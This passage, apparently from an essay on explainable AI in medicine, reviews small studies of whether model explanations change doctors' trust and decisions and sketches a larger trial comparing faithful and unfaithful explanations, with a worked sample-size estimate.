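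Trust did not rise either. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.5 to 3.1, but neither change was significant. By the end of the whole study, though, participants were significantly less comfortable with the idea of using such software in their own practice, and their average score had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5.

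These results count against the claim that explanations get doctors to use a model. The study measured how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the model's, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. The average was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, not a significant difference. If uptake in the cancer example roughly matched those figures, doctors would find 86.5 cancers with the black box and 85 with the interpretable model. One participant said that proof of accuracy was all the explanation they needed, which is close to London's view.

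Ten people are too few to rule out a useful benefit, and the format was unfamiliar. Both this study and *Fool Me Once?* used images, the kind of data for which Cinà and colleagues expect explanations to be hardest to check. We can learn little from either about a scorecard that lists a patient's age and blood pressure.

### The missing comparison

As of 2026, no published trial appears to have given some doctors faithful explanations and others unfaithful ones and compared their decisions. Existing studies address related questions. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a 2024 review, covers seven imaging studies. Explanations were associated with more trust in four of them and had little or no effect in two, and the last was inconclusive. But more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. In *Explainable artificial intelligence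 for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) therefore want researchers to ask whether an explanation justifies relying on the prediction.

In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* (2024), nine radiologists assessed breast ultrasound scans first on their own and then with a prototype network. They saw the network's estimate of cancer risk and its explanation together, so the results can't show which of the two changed their minds.

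A better trial would show every doctor the same predictions from the same model. One group would see no explanation, another would see explanations that had passed faithfulness tests, and a third would see equally convincing ones that had failed. With an additive model, for example, the third group could see the curves of a different model that was just as accurate. The researchers would count how often each group rejected wrong predictions and how often it rejected right ones.

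Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting a rise from 20% to 38% in the share of missed cancers that doctors catch takes about 90 missed cancers per group, by a standard calculation that treats every reading as independent. At 13 misses per 1,000 patients, that means roughly 7,000 patients in each group. Researchers can use fewer patients by adding errors, as Kayser and colleagues did when they made 30% of the advice wrong. But doctors may check the advice more carefully when 30% of it is wrong than when one in 63 cleared patients has a missed cancer.

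Even this trial would not measure the harm from lower accuracy, since every group would use the same model. A hospital choosing between two models would need to compare doctors using the black box with doctors using the interpretable model and its explanations, and count the patients each group misses.
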